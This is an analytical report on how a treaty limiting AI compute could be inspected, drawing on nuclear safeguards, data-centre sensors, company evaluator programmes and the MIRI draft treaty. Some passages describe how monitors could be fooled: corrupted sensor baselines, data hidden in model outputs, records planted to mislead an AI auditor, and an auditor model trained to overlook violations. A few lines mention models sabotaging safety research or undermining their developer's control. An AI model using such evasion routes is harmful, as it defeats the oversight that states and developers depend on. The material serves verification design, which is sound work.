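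In June 2022 the Board passed a resolution criticizing Iran, and Iran told the agency that it was removing the equipment installed under the 2015 deal. This included 27 cameras, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. About 40 others stayed because they were installed under Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement. The equipment under the deal had monitored centrifuge production and uranium mines and stores, among other things. Grossi said the agency would lose continuity of knowledge within three or four weeks, according to The Iran Primer's *Part 3*.

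Rotor tubes, which spin inside centrifuges, illustrate the loss most clearly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors know Iran had 1,000 tubes when the recordings ended, and that they count 1,400 two years later. Iran may have made 400 in the meantime, or it may have made 1,000 and taken 600 to a secret plant. Inspectors could not use cameras installed afterwards to determine which had happened. The IAEA reported that it could not recover full continuity of knowledge of Iran's rotor production since 23 February 2021, because some data were already missing. At best, it could have checked that Iran's own account was consistent with the remaining data. The deal was never restored, so Iran never had to hand over the recordings.

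Iran saw the extra monitoring as something it had accepted in exchange for an end to sanctions, and in its view the United States had stopped keeping its side of the deal. Iran could remove the equipment it had accepted under the deal while leaving in place the cameras under its safeguards agreement. An AI agreement that left cameras to a side arrangement would expose them to the same kind of bargaining. AI chips, like rotor tubes, are valuable, portable and hard to account for after a gap in monitoring.

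### Cameras and power sensors in data centres

Inspectors of AI computing could use five main kinds of equipment, none of which would be enough alone.

| Equipment | What it could show | Who could defeat it | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Whether anyone moved or rewired chips | The host, by blocking the view | Available |
| Power and current sensors | Whether chips are doing work like that declared | The host, by corrupting the recording used for comparison | Laboratory tests |
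| Network taps | Which data entered and left | The host, by using another way out | Designs |
| Features inside chips | Which code and data a chip used | The chip's maker, or anyone who steals its keys | Partly available, not for large training runs |
| A jointly trusted data centre | Whether declared work gives the declared result | The host, with forged records | None known to exist |

Cameras are the easiest monitoring equipment to introduce. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that inspections and camera monitoring could start immediately. Data centres already use security cameras, so a host would have little reason to object to filming itself, though it could object to foreigners seeing the footage. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check on site, like those the IAEA uses. The footage could then stay in the building, but the host might refuse to hand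 it over after a dispute, as Iran did.

Electrical sensors can give some indication of what a chip is computing, which a camera can't, and researchers have begun to test them against operators who disguise their work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip sat idle, ran a small model or trained one. Kimpson's software learned only the pattern of the permitted activities (idling and inference) and flagged everything else.

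The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, even though Kimpson had disguised some of the training in five ways. It also detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, half of them within about three seconds. Two other teams in 2026 had instead taught their software to recognise examples of training. Kimpson reports that they reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but that detection fell to between 43% and 88% against some disguises that were new to the software. In one of those studies, a second test raised detection back to at least 98%.

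Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate per chip, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors might ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run should set off many sensors together. Nobody has yet shown that this approach works in a full data centre, and Kimpson did not test disguises adapted to fool this particular monitor.

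The weakest point is the recording of permitted work, which inspectors make on the host's own chips. If the recording is incomplete, inspectors will notice, because the monitor will raise alarms about permitted work. But if the host secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors can check for this by running known training work on the chip, although Kimpson found that this doesn't detect every corrupted recording. It would be better for inspectors to control what the chip runs while they record.

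The sensor itself raises a certification problem. Kimpson's sensor sampled the current about 200,000 times a second, far more often than an ordinary power meter, so a host would want to know what else someone could learn from the data. To reassure hosts, Baker and colleagues propose using simple, published designs, scanning every device, and dismantling a random sample. They would also physically limit how much data a device can send. Precise accounting might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors. One per rack would be cheaper but would miss more.

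### Taps on the network

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a network tap, a device that copies or records data passing along a cable, for every link between a data centre's computers and the outside world. The tap computes hashes of the traffic, which are short strings that would change if anyone altered the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the host keeps the data. If the inspectors later ask about a particular hash, the host must send the matching data to a protected site for checking. If the host substituted more innocent data, the hashes wouldn't match.

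The design largely avoids the conflict between authentication and certification. Each side supplies its own processors, and neither has to trust the other's. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, give each side a copy of what the other's processor sends. The host can recompute every hash and confirm that the inspectors receive nothing else. The device also needs random numbers, and a side that chose them alone could use them to hide a message. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

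The tap would show what left the building, but a host could still train a forbidden model and keep it inside. A host might also hide data in the answers its models give customers. In the worst case, a centre with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. If inspectors could reproduce the answers exactly, the host could hide less data in them.

The scheme works only if data has no other way out, so somebody still has to watch the building for hidden cables and transmitters. Its designers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but the complete system still needs testing.

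Taps between the chips could catch forbidden training in progress. But Baker and colleagues note that the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign networking hardware, some of which comes in the same package as the AI chip. If the chips encrypted their traffic, the host would also have to share the keys.

### Features inside the chips

A chip could in principle report on its own work. NVIDIA's H100 has a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the chip's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. Such a chip could sign a certificate that a model came from particular code and data, and inspectors would check the signature without seeing the code or data. In April 2026 Ansari judged that the technology was better suited to checking work on a single chip than training runs on thousands, and that it needed more research before governments could rely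 on it.

Chips are also much harder to authenticate than cameras. A Chinese host may suspect hidden functions in an American-designed chip, and American inspectors would suspect the same of a Chinese one. A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, found that no single way of checking chip design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

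Accidental flaws matter too. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such security features made by Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after making the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so inspectors might have to rely on chips with a known weakness for years.

Some proposals would also let a chip enforce the rules. The chip might slow down unless it regularly received a new licence, so whoever issued the licences could stop the host's AI systems. Seals and cameras don't give inspectors that power, and even a host that trusted the chip could reasonably refuse to grant it. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which a few of the host's own chips approve the licences while inspectors monitor all communication with them. The inspectors would know which chips were running but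 couldn't turn them off.

### A data centre that both sides trust

Inspectors need a place to re-run a sample of declared training where they cannot read the host's code and data. Harack and colleagues describe a way to do this with two keys. Equipment at the host's data centre encrypts the results of a run, including the finished model, with one key from each side, so neither side can decrypt them alone. The encrypted data go to a neutral centre, where computers carry out the checks without showing the data to the inspectors. If the checks find no problems, the inspecting side gives its key to the host. The host can then use the model, but the inspectors never receive a readable copy.

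The scheme resembles Iran's joint seals but improves on them. The encrypted copy can be kept outside the host's territory so that the host can't destroy it, and the inspectors still can't read it. Camera footage could be stored the same way.

Baker and colleagues explain how the two sides could share control of such a centre. The inspecting side would supply, guard and operate the computers, so the host could not rig the test. The host would control what leaves by having people it trusts manage an outer room, block radio signals, search the staff for storage devices and limit outgoing data.

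A host might still forge records so that the sampled parts looked genuine, and researchers are working on tests to catch this. The centre can also repeat a calculation most reliably on the same kind of chip, but the inspectors may distrust the chip's maker. They could instead imitate the chip in software, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs around 10,000 times as much as using the real one, so inspectors could do it only for very small samples.

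Chips may also round numbers differently when they repeat a calculation, which makes an honest record look slightly wrong and lets a dishonest host blame rounding for errors in a false one. This is becoming less of a problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites software released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2026 that makes a large commercial model's results exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

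The two-key scheme gives the inspecting side new power, because it could withhold its key while it asked further questions and so stop the host from using a model that was expensive to train. Harack and colleagues regard this as useful pressure to resolve doubts. A host might call it blackmail, and would probably want a deadline or a neutral party who could release the key.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart called mutually trusted computing "a tall order", but in 2025 Harack and colleagues thought that states could verify rules on computing in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Building a small pilot centre would be a good test, because the parties could settle who guards which door before a treaty depended on it.

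### Could software or an AI model read the secrets?

An inspector who has read a secret training method can't forget it, but a program could read the same records inside a sealed computer, give its answer and then be erased. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes AI safety audits that work roughly like this, inside a protected area of a chip called an enclave. The enclave first proves which software it contains, from the firmware up to the audit program. Each participant checks this proof itself, and the data go in only if every part matches what the participants approved.

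Both sides would still have to trust that the secret keys inside the chip had not leaked and that the manufacturer had protected the keys it uses to vouch for genuine chips. The software must also be open to examination, since a secret program could copy the data out of the enclave. This arrangement replaces trust in the inspector with trust in the chip's manufacturer. A Chinese host that had rejected American inspectors might not want to rely on an American chip company.

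Ordinary software can check whether two results match, but it is less useful for questions that need judgement, such as whether an odd piece of code disguises a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI model trusted by both sides could answer complex questions without revealing the secret information its answers are based on.

The host would have to trust that the model's answers did not reveal secrets. The parties could limit the answers to "yes", "no" and "unclear", but an inspector who could ask unlimited questions might still extract a secret piece by piece. Harack and colleagues warn of a similar danger when states compare secret data about power grids. The host would therefore want to approve the questions in advance.

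The inspectors would have to trust that nobody had trained the model to overlook certain violations, and that the host had not planted text in its records to mislead the model. A hash can prove that both sides are using the same model, but not how it will behave, and engineers can't read a model's weights like a program. Authentication and certification conflict here too, because the host wants to examine the model before giving it any secrets, but a host with its own copy could test false records until it found some that the model accepted.

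The measures developed for radiation detectors might help. The parties could approve several models and choose one at random after the host had committed itself to its records. Inspectors could add records of known violations to test whether the model detects them. If the model flagged a violation, both sides could check the result by running it again on the same records, but they couldn't check a human inspector's memory this way. A person whom both sides accepted could then read only the disputed part.

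Even so, governments would care who made the model. A host that can refuse a rival's citizen as an inspector would also want to refuse a rival's AI system, but the designation rules in existing inspection agreements cover only people.

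## What inspection rights exist or are proposed for AI?

Outsiders already examine AI models and exported AI chips at a company's invitation, under American export controls, or under European Union law, but none of these arrangements is an inspection treaty between states. The fullest draft of such a treaty comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has two versions, which differ on whether the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory.

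### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic lets the evaluators see this material, and they publish their conclusions.

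According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with much the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. They can therefore see how Anthropic trains its models and whether its safeguards work, while most outside testers see only a finished model.

The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that Anthropic withholds information such as customers' data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models from METR's evaluators. The evaluators also work with other companies, so Anthropic worries that they might accidentally leak a design. It considers the design seldom relevant to risk, and can approve an exception when it is. METR must also keep these evaluators' work from the rest of its staff.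 The arrangement resembles managed access under the Additional Protocol, except that the IAEA decides which checks it needs, while Anthropic itself decides whether an exception is justified.

METR can publish without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can demand redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, but it has the final say on what falls into them. METR may disclose what access it had and say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, the company decides what an evaluator sees, and the evaluator needs its approval to publish anything.

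Press accounts of the terms do not reveal who picked the six people or whether Anthropic can have one of them replaced. Anthropic chose METR and has set criteria for evaluators, including that they hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially. A month before the terms came out, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that Anthropic could, at its discretion, revoke any authority METR had. The contract may since have given METR firmer rights, but Anthropic entered it voluntarily and need not renew it.

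Gyges also objected to the social ties between METR's staff and employees of AI companies, which METR had disclosed. States usually complain that inspectors are hostile, but when the inspected party picks the inspectors, the public has more reason to worry that they are too friendly.

METR published two assessments of Anthropic that autumn, both under terms that gave the company more control than the October arrangement does. The first reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or cut any passage, but reportedly did neither. METR read the confidential version and judged that the risk of models sabotaging safety research was higher in two respects than the public version suggested, and that the company's monitoring was weaker. It recommended that Anthropic release four of the details it had withheld.

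The second assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with its researchers, though it could decline individual requests. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

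A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined to give the committee the full report because the information could help other developers move faster (White, 2026). White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee had no inspectors and no agreement that entitled it to the evidence, whereas the IAEA's Board would not have to ask an inspected plant for the findings of the IAEA's own inspectors.

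### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

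OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but found that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge.

Apollo had secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. The limits may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it if they did. Apollo's right to describe these limits makes an inconclusive report harder to mistake for a favourable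 one, but it does not widen Apollo's access.

OpenAI chose the four organisations. Its protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which presumably restrict who can serve, but it is unclear whether OpenAI can have an individual removed. METR now works at both companies, so commercial rivals can accept the same evaluator if it keeps each company's secrets from the other. Rival governments might be less willing to share an evaluator, because they would fear espionage as well as commercial leaks.

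These evaluators study models and safety practices. Nobody has asked them to count chips or check the size of a training run, so even with complete access they would not be verifying a limit on compute.

### American checks on exported chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sends officials abroad to check on chips. In these end-use checks, they visit a foreign buyer before controlled goods arrive, or afterwards to see whether the buyer still has them and is using them as promised. Matching serial numbers with an inventory, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend, would be part of such a visit.

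An American export licence can't give American officials a right to enter a building in China, so they depend on China's Ministry of Commerce. Under an understanding the two governments reached in 2004, the ministry arranges the visits and sends its own officials along. It can stop a check by not arranging the visit, without having to reject an inspector.

In October 2022 the Bureau adopted a policy to counter this tactic. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, the Bureau begins the process of adding the buyer to its Unverified List, which makes American exports to that company harder. After another 60 days, it begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List, which often cuts off those exports. That December it removed about 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List after the ministry helped complete the checks.

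The Bureau can impose this penalty without proving that anyone diverted goods and without a vote by an international board. But the penalty falls on the buyer, even if the buyer was willing to be inspected, and it works only while the buyer needs American goods. It would not deter the operator of a Chinese data centre full of Chinese chips. An end-use check also covers only the exported goods, so it would miss other chips in the building. Finding an exported chip in the right rack does not show what it has been computing.

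Chip sales to the Gulf have also come with conditions, though little about them is public. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia of up to the equivalent of 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips each. Both companies must meet strict security and reporting requirements, but the department's announcement did not describe a right for American inspectors to enter their data centres.

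A separate American programme does include a right of inspection. Its "validated end-users" can receive export-controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment, and in return they agree to on-site reviews by US officials. The Commerce Department opened the programme to foreign data centres in 2024. Even if an operator has agreed to reviews, the host state could still refuse the officials visas.

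### The European Commission's powers

European law goes further than the company arrangements because developers can't decline to take part. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose AI model either to check compliance when the developer's documents leave it unclear or to investigate serious risks across the EU. The Commission can demand access to the model through its API or other technical means, including access to source code.

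The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. The Act requires them to be independent of AI developers, and Article 92 gives the developer no right to approve them individually. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these rules.

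Article 92 of the EU AI Act is a poor template for verifying a treaty. It provides for access to a model but not entry to a data centre, and the Act exempts the AI systems a rival state would most want to inspect, those used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the people | What they examine | If the host limits access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic chose METR; unclear for individuals | Models, training and safeguards | METR can disclose what access it had |
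| OpenAI's pilot | OpenAI chose the groups; unclear for individuals | Agreed questions about models and safeguards | Apollo can explain the limits publicly |
| US end-use checks in China | The US government; the Chinese ministry arranges visits | Exported goods | The buyer may lose American supplies |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Models, including source code | The Commission can fine the developer |

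### Declared data centres in the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until somebody knows how to do it safely. A second version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both texts are illustrations, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

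Both versions would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues say the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times that much. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. Developers could use no more than 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models.

Under Article V, each state would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so using one to break the ban would be slow.

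The state would give the inspecting body a register of each cluster's location, chips, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Sites should be easy for inspectors to reach, for example within 12 hours of an international airport. If a state had too many sites to monitor, the inspecting body could ask it to merge some. Companies would keep ownership of their chips but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving them. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

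Under Article V, states should also avoid keeping AI chips beside unrelated computers. This would make the chips easier to monitor and reduce what inspectors learn about anything else, which would ease the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Scher and colleagues admit that separating them might not be worth the inconvenience, since many data centres house both.

Article VII commits states to "continuous on-site verification" of how declared chips are used. The *Tentative Draft* lists possible methods, including resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and re-running declared work. The agency's technical staff would choose and update the methods, subject to the governing council. A host would therefore lose its right under INFCIRC/153 to refuse a particular camera.

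If the agency could not get enough assurance about what certain chips were doing, the host would have to switch them off, and inspectors or approved devices would check that they stayed off. Obstruction would therefore hurt the host much more than it does under nuclear safeguards. When Iran removed cameras in 2022, it could keep making centrifuges. Under this draft, a state that kept inspectors out of a declared data centre would lose the right to use it, although the agency would still need some access to confirm that the chips were off.

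The draft allows for secret work by having the agency treat clusters differently according to how likely they are to run AI and how sensitive they are for national security. Article VII does not specify what a sensitive site could keep from inspectors, or who would decide that a site was sensitive. Such sites would presumably get less physical inspection and more monitoring by instruments, since otherwise the clause would offer a military host little. But the clause contains no exemption from the rule on switching chips off, so if the reduced access left the agency unable to tell what a site's chips were doing, they would have to be switched off.

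Article IX of the *Tentative Draft* would extend inspection beyond chips by letting the agency interview AI researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. METR's team at Anthropic is the nearest existing equivalent of those auditors, but the treaty's auditors would work for an international agency that the company had not chosen.

### Permission to train

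The two versions differ on who approves the medium-sized training runs. In the *Tentative Draft*, the International Superintelligence Agency reviews the plans. If it does not answer within 30 days, the run counts as approved. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes, but the state can appeal against excessive delays.

The paper by Scher and colleagues proposes that American and Chinese inspectors both be at the training site and approve a run in writing before it begins. Silence would count as a refusal. Inspectors from either country could withhold approval or demand changes, and Article IV of the proposal does not limit their reasons.

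This would reverse the usual effect of rejecting an inspector. If China kept out every American inspector, it could not lawfully start the training run. The host would therefore want the inspectors to arrive, much as the United States and Russia each wanted their own inspectors admitted under New START. But an American inspector could also delay a harmless Chinese medical model to gain bargaining leverage, and China could respond in the same way. A developer in a third country would need the consent of both powers, but its country would have no inspector who could withhold consent from them.

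Inspectors would learn a great deal, because a state would have to submit all the training code and, in the paper's version, all the training data, for review on site or through a secure system. On request, it would also have to hand over saved copies of the model, including the finished one. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices, but they could remember a training method. Under the paper's version, the treaty's technical staff would also share information about declared runs with the American and Chinese governments. The *Tentative Draft* would keep such information confidential unless the agency found a violation.

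The draft would make these secrets less valuable than they are today. In the paper's version, larger runs could use only techniques on an approved list, and both versions would restrict research into better techniques. A host would therefore have fewer novel methods for an inspector to steal, though it would still need to protect its data and any military uses of the model.

### Challenge inspections within 24 hours

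*Article X* in the website version provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Any state could request one if it had credible information about dangerous AI activities, and the agency's analysis could also prompt one. If the council approved the inspection, the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the agency's call. Meanwhile, officials from the agency or any member state could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles as they left. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, people on foot and private cars may leave without a search.

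A host could face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless a majority of the council changed the limit. Visits to declared data centres would not count towards it. The limit protects a state from harassment, but it does not vary with the number of data centres a country has. If rivals used up the 20 inspections on weak suspicions, a later and better-founded request would have to wait unless the council raised the limit.

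The inspectors would need approval from both the host and the state that requested the inspection. This is stricter than any of the nuclear or chemical agreements, which let only the host refuse an inspector. The requesting state's veto might prevent the host from filling the team with friendly or unqualified people. This veto makes less sense when the agency starts an inspection itself, since there is no requesting state.

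*Article X* would have the agency and the member states maintain lists of approved inspectors, which could make the 24-hour deadline realistic. But it sets no deadline for approving a name and has no rule for what happens if a state does not respond. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it also does not forbid the host to withdraw its approval once the agency has called the inspection. Suppose the United States requested an inspection in China and the agency proposed eight people from the list. Unless its earlier approval was binding, China could object to all eight that evening and keep the inspectors out without openly denying access to the site.

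The article also has no equivalent of the IAEA's "repeated refusal" clause. A state could take repeated refusals to the council under the draft's general dispute procedure, which gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Those steps alone can take longer than the 24 hours within which inspectors are supposed to enter the site.

### Can a great power block an inspection of itself?

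| Question | Paper by Scher and colleagues | *Tentative Draft* on the book's website |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council? | The United States and China at first; others may join | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones |
| What does a challenge inspection need? | Consensus | A majority |
| Can the host vote? | Nothing in Article III stops it | Nothing in Article III stops it |
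| Can China block an inspection in China by its own vote? | Yes | No |
| Can the technical staff act against a great power's wishes? | Each council member can veto their decisions | Yes, if a majority of the council agrees |

Under Article III of the paper, the council approves challenge inspections, and all its "proactive" decisions need consensus. The article does not define "proactive", but ordering an inspection almost certainly qualifies. If the United States suspected a hidden data centre in China, China could therefore veto the inspection. Either country could also veto an inspection of a friendly third state, and every country that joined the council later would gain the same power.

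Under the website's terms, China would have one vote in fifteen. *Article X* requires a majority of the council, or eight votes, so to block an inspection China would need seven other members to vote against it or abstain. Article III requires only "a majority" and sets a quorum of two-thirds. If "a majority" meant a majority of the members present, six votes could be enough when only the minimum ten members attended.

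If China could reject inspectors after the vote, it could still avoid an inspection by rejecting all of them. That would be more awkward than voting no in the paper's council, which the treaty allows, because China would have helped draw up the list and would look as though it was breaking the rules.

Scher and colleagues favour the consensus rule because they think no agreement can work without both powers, and that such states will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests. They also expect each power to check on the other with its own intelligence services as well as through the treaty, so an accuser whose inspection was blocked would still have another source of information. This argument is good for large data centres, which satellites can find, but weaker for small hidden ones, where a challenge inspection would be most useful.

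The precedents cited in the MIRI draft support consensus less than its commentary suggests. The draft compares its council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which oversees nuclear safeguards, but that Board can act by majority. It takes challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Convention's own council vote to stop it. Both versions of the draft instead require a vote in favour, as the test-ban treaty does, so inaction would favour the host.

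### Inspection and attack

Iraq and Iran feared that inspections would help an enemy choose targets. The MIRI draft comes close to making target selection a purpose of its register. Article XII of the *Tentative Draft* allows a state to take "Protective Actions" against anyone developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty. These may include sabotage through computer networks, seizure of chips and military strikes, but only as a last resort and, except in emergencies, after measures such as sanctions. In their notes on gathering chips into fewer sites, Scher and colleagues write that "consolidated assets are easier to surveil and disable if necessary".

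A state has less to gain from breaking the agreement if it knows that others could quickly destroy its chips. But declaring where those chips are would require even an honest state to give its rivals a list of targets and then let them inspect the buildings. Satellites already show where the largest data centres are, so the list would reveal most about the smaller ones and about how the chips inside are connected. A state that feared a pretext for an attack would have a strong motive to limit what inspectors learn about entrances, power supplies and cooling. Inspectors don't need this information to identify a training run from its records.

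The consensus rule is in tension with this article. A state that can't get an inspection approved may remain suspicious under a treaty that permits force, even though the inspection might have shown that the suspicion was wrong.

### What other proposals leave open

Most other proposals describe inspectors' tasks in more detail than their selection. Nearly all the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, but this does not establish whether a host could refuse a particular inspector. Wasil and colleagues group ten verification methods by how much cooperation they need. They class inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers as "access-dependent", meaning that they require the approval of the state under suspicion. This definition does not specify whether the state approves inspections once, when it signs the agreement, or again for each visit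 and each inspector.

Harack and colleagues at Oxford largely try to make the inspector's identity matter less. Under their two-key scheme, the inspecting side never receives a readable copy of the host's model, so the host would have less to fear from a rival's engineers. But people must still install and guard the equipment, and the host would want to choose or watch them. Designation rules would therefore still be needed, though they could cover fewer people.

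Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala come closest to addressing who inspects. In their terms, the *Tentative Draft* would create a new treaty inspectorate. Scher and colleagues propose combining such a body with inspection by the parties. American and Chinese inspectors would approve training runs, and a technical body would coordinate the rest. Member states would also conduct challenge inspections themselves, which departs from past practice, since institutions carried out most of the challenge verifications that Chennery and colleagues counted.

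A mixed inspectorate would probably need two sets of designation rules. If China objected to an inspector from the technical body, the body could send someone of another nationality. But where the treaty requires an American inspector's signature, nobody from a neutral country could take that inspector's place, so China could object to particular Americans but would eventually have to accept some.

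## How much can access be limited before a compute check fails?

Inspectors can accept escorts, covered screens and a cap on the number of machines they examine, and still have a good chance of finding a forbidden training run. They have almost no chance if the host can choose which machines to hide after it learns they are coming, or can keep them outside until it has finished the run and erased the evidence.

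### Checking a sample of servers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre has 12,500 servers, each holding eight H100 chips. The host says they all run inference, but 500 of them (4%) are secretly training a model. Inspectors pick servers at random and find out whether each one is doing what the host declared. If a share *f* of the servers runs undeclared work, *n* checks will all miss it with a probability of about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one offending server is therefore about

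1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* = 4% and *n* = 75, the chance of finding at least one involved server is about 95%, even though the inspectors have checked fewer than one server in a hundred. The number of checks needed depends heavily on the share of servers involved and hardly at all on the size of the building. For the same 95% chance, inspectors would need about 300 checks if 1% of the servers were involved, and about 3,000 if 0.1% were.

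*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model held in its memory. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips, and a single fingerprint from a forbidden run could prove the violation.

A host could use fewer servers for longer. The 4,000 chips in the example would need about three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ban threshold in the MIRI draft. About 390 chips could do it in a month, and a single round of 75 checks would have only a 25% chance of finding one of their servers. But Shavit shows that a host gains little by slowing a run if inspections recur, because a longer run goes through more of them. Ten rounds of 75 checks during that month would bring the chance back to about 94%.

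### Closing rooms

The formula works only if inspectors can pick any server. If the host may close rooms after it receives notice, it can close the ones that hold the 500 servers, and the chance of finding them falls to zero however many others the inspectors check. A cap on the closed area helps only if that area holds fewer servers than the forbidden run uses. A 5% cap, like the one in the nuclear test-ban treaty, would let the host close off 625 servers in this data centre, enough to hide all 500.

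Limiting the number of checks weakens an inspection much less than letting the host choose where they take place. If the host allowed 30 checks instead of 75 but let the inspectors pick the servers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors pick the buildings, they would still have a 71% chance of detecting a violation.

| Restriction in the invented example | Chance of finding at least one of the 500 servers |
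|---|---|
| None; 75 checks | 95% |
| Only 30 checks, but inspectors choose the servers | 71% |
| Each check recognises undeclared work only half the time | 78% |
| Host closes off 250 of the 500 after notice | 79% |
| Host closes off all 500 after notice | 0 |
| Host stops the work before inspectors enter, and no records exist | 0 |

Even if the closed room is fixed in advance, the host could put the forbidden work there from the first day, so inspectors also need to monitor what crosses the room's boundary, including electricity, data and equipment. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that a working H100 draws about one kilowatt, counting its share of the rest of the server. The 500 servers would need about 4 megawatts before cooling. If the closed room's supply could deliver only a tenth of that, the room could run at most about 50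 such servers.

Even 50 servers could reach the ban threshold in about a month, so keeping an unmonitored room small isn't enough to justify it. The MIRI draft allows unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s, or two servers. A closed room within that limit would add little risk, but it would be too small for most of the military or commercial work a host might want to protect.

A larger closed room would need a meter that can distinguish training from inference. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with this cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter on a whole facility that was supposed to be running inference. Their software, which follows the cycle even when it drifts, detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five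 minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

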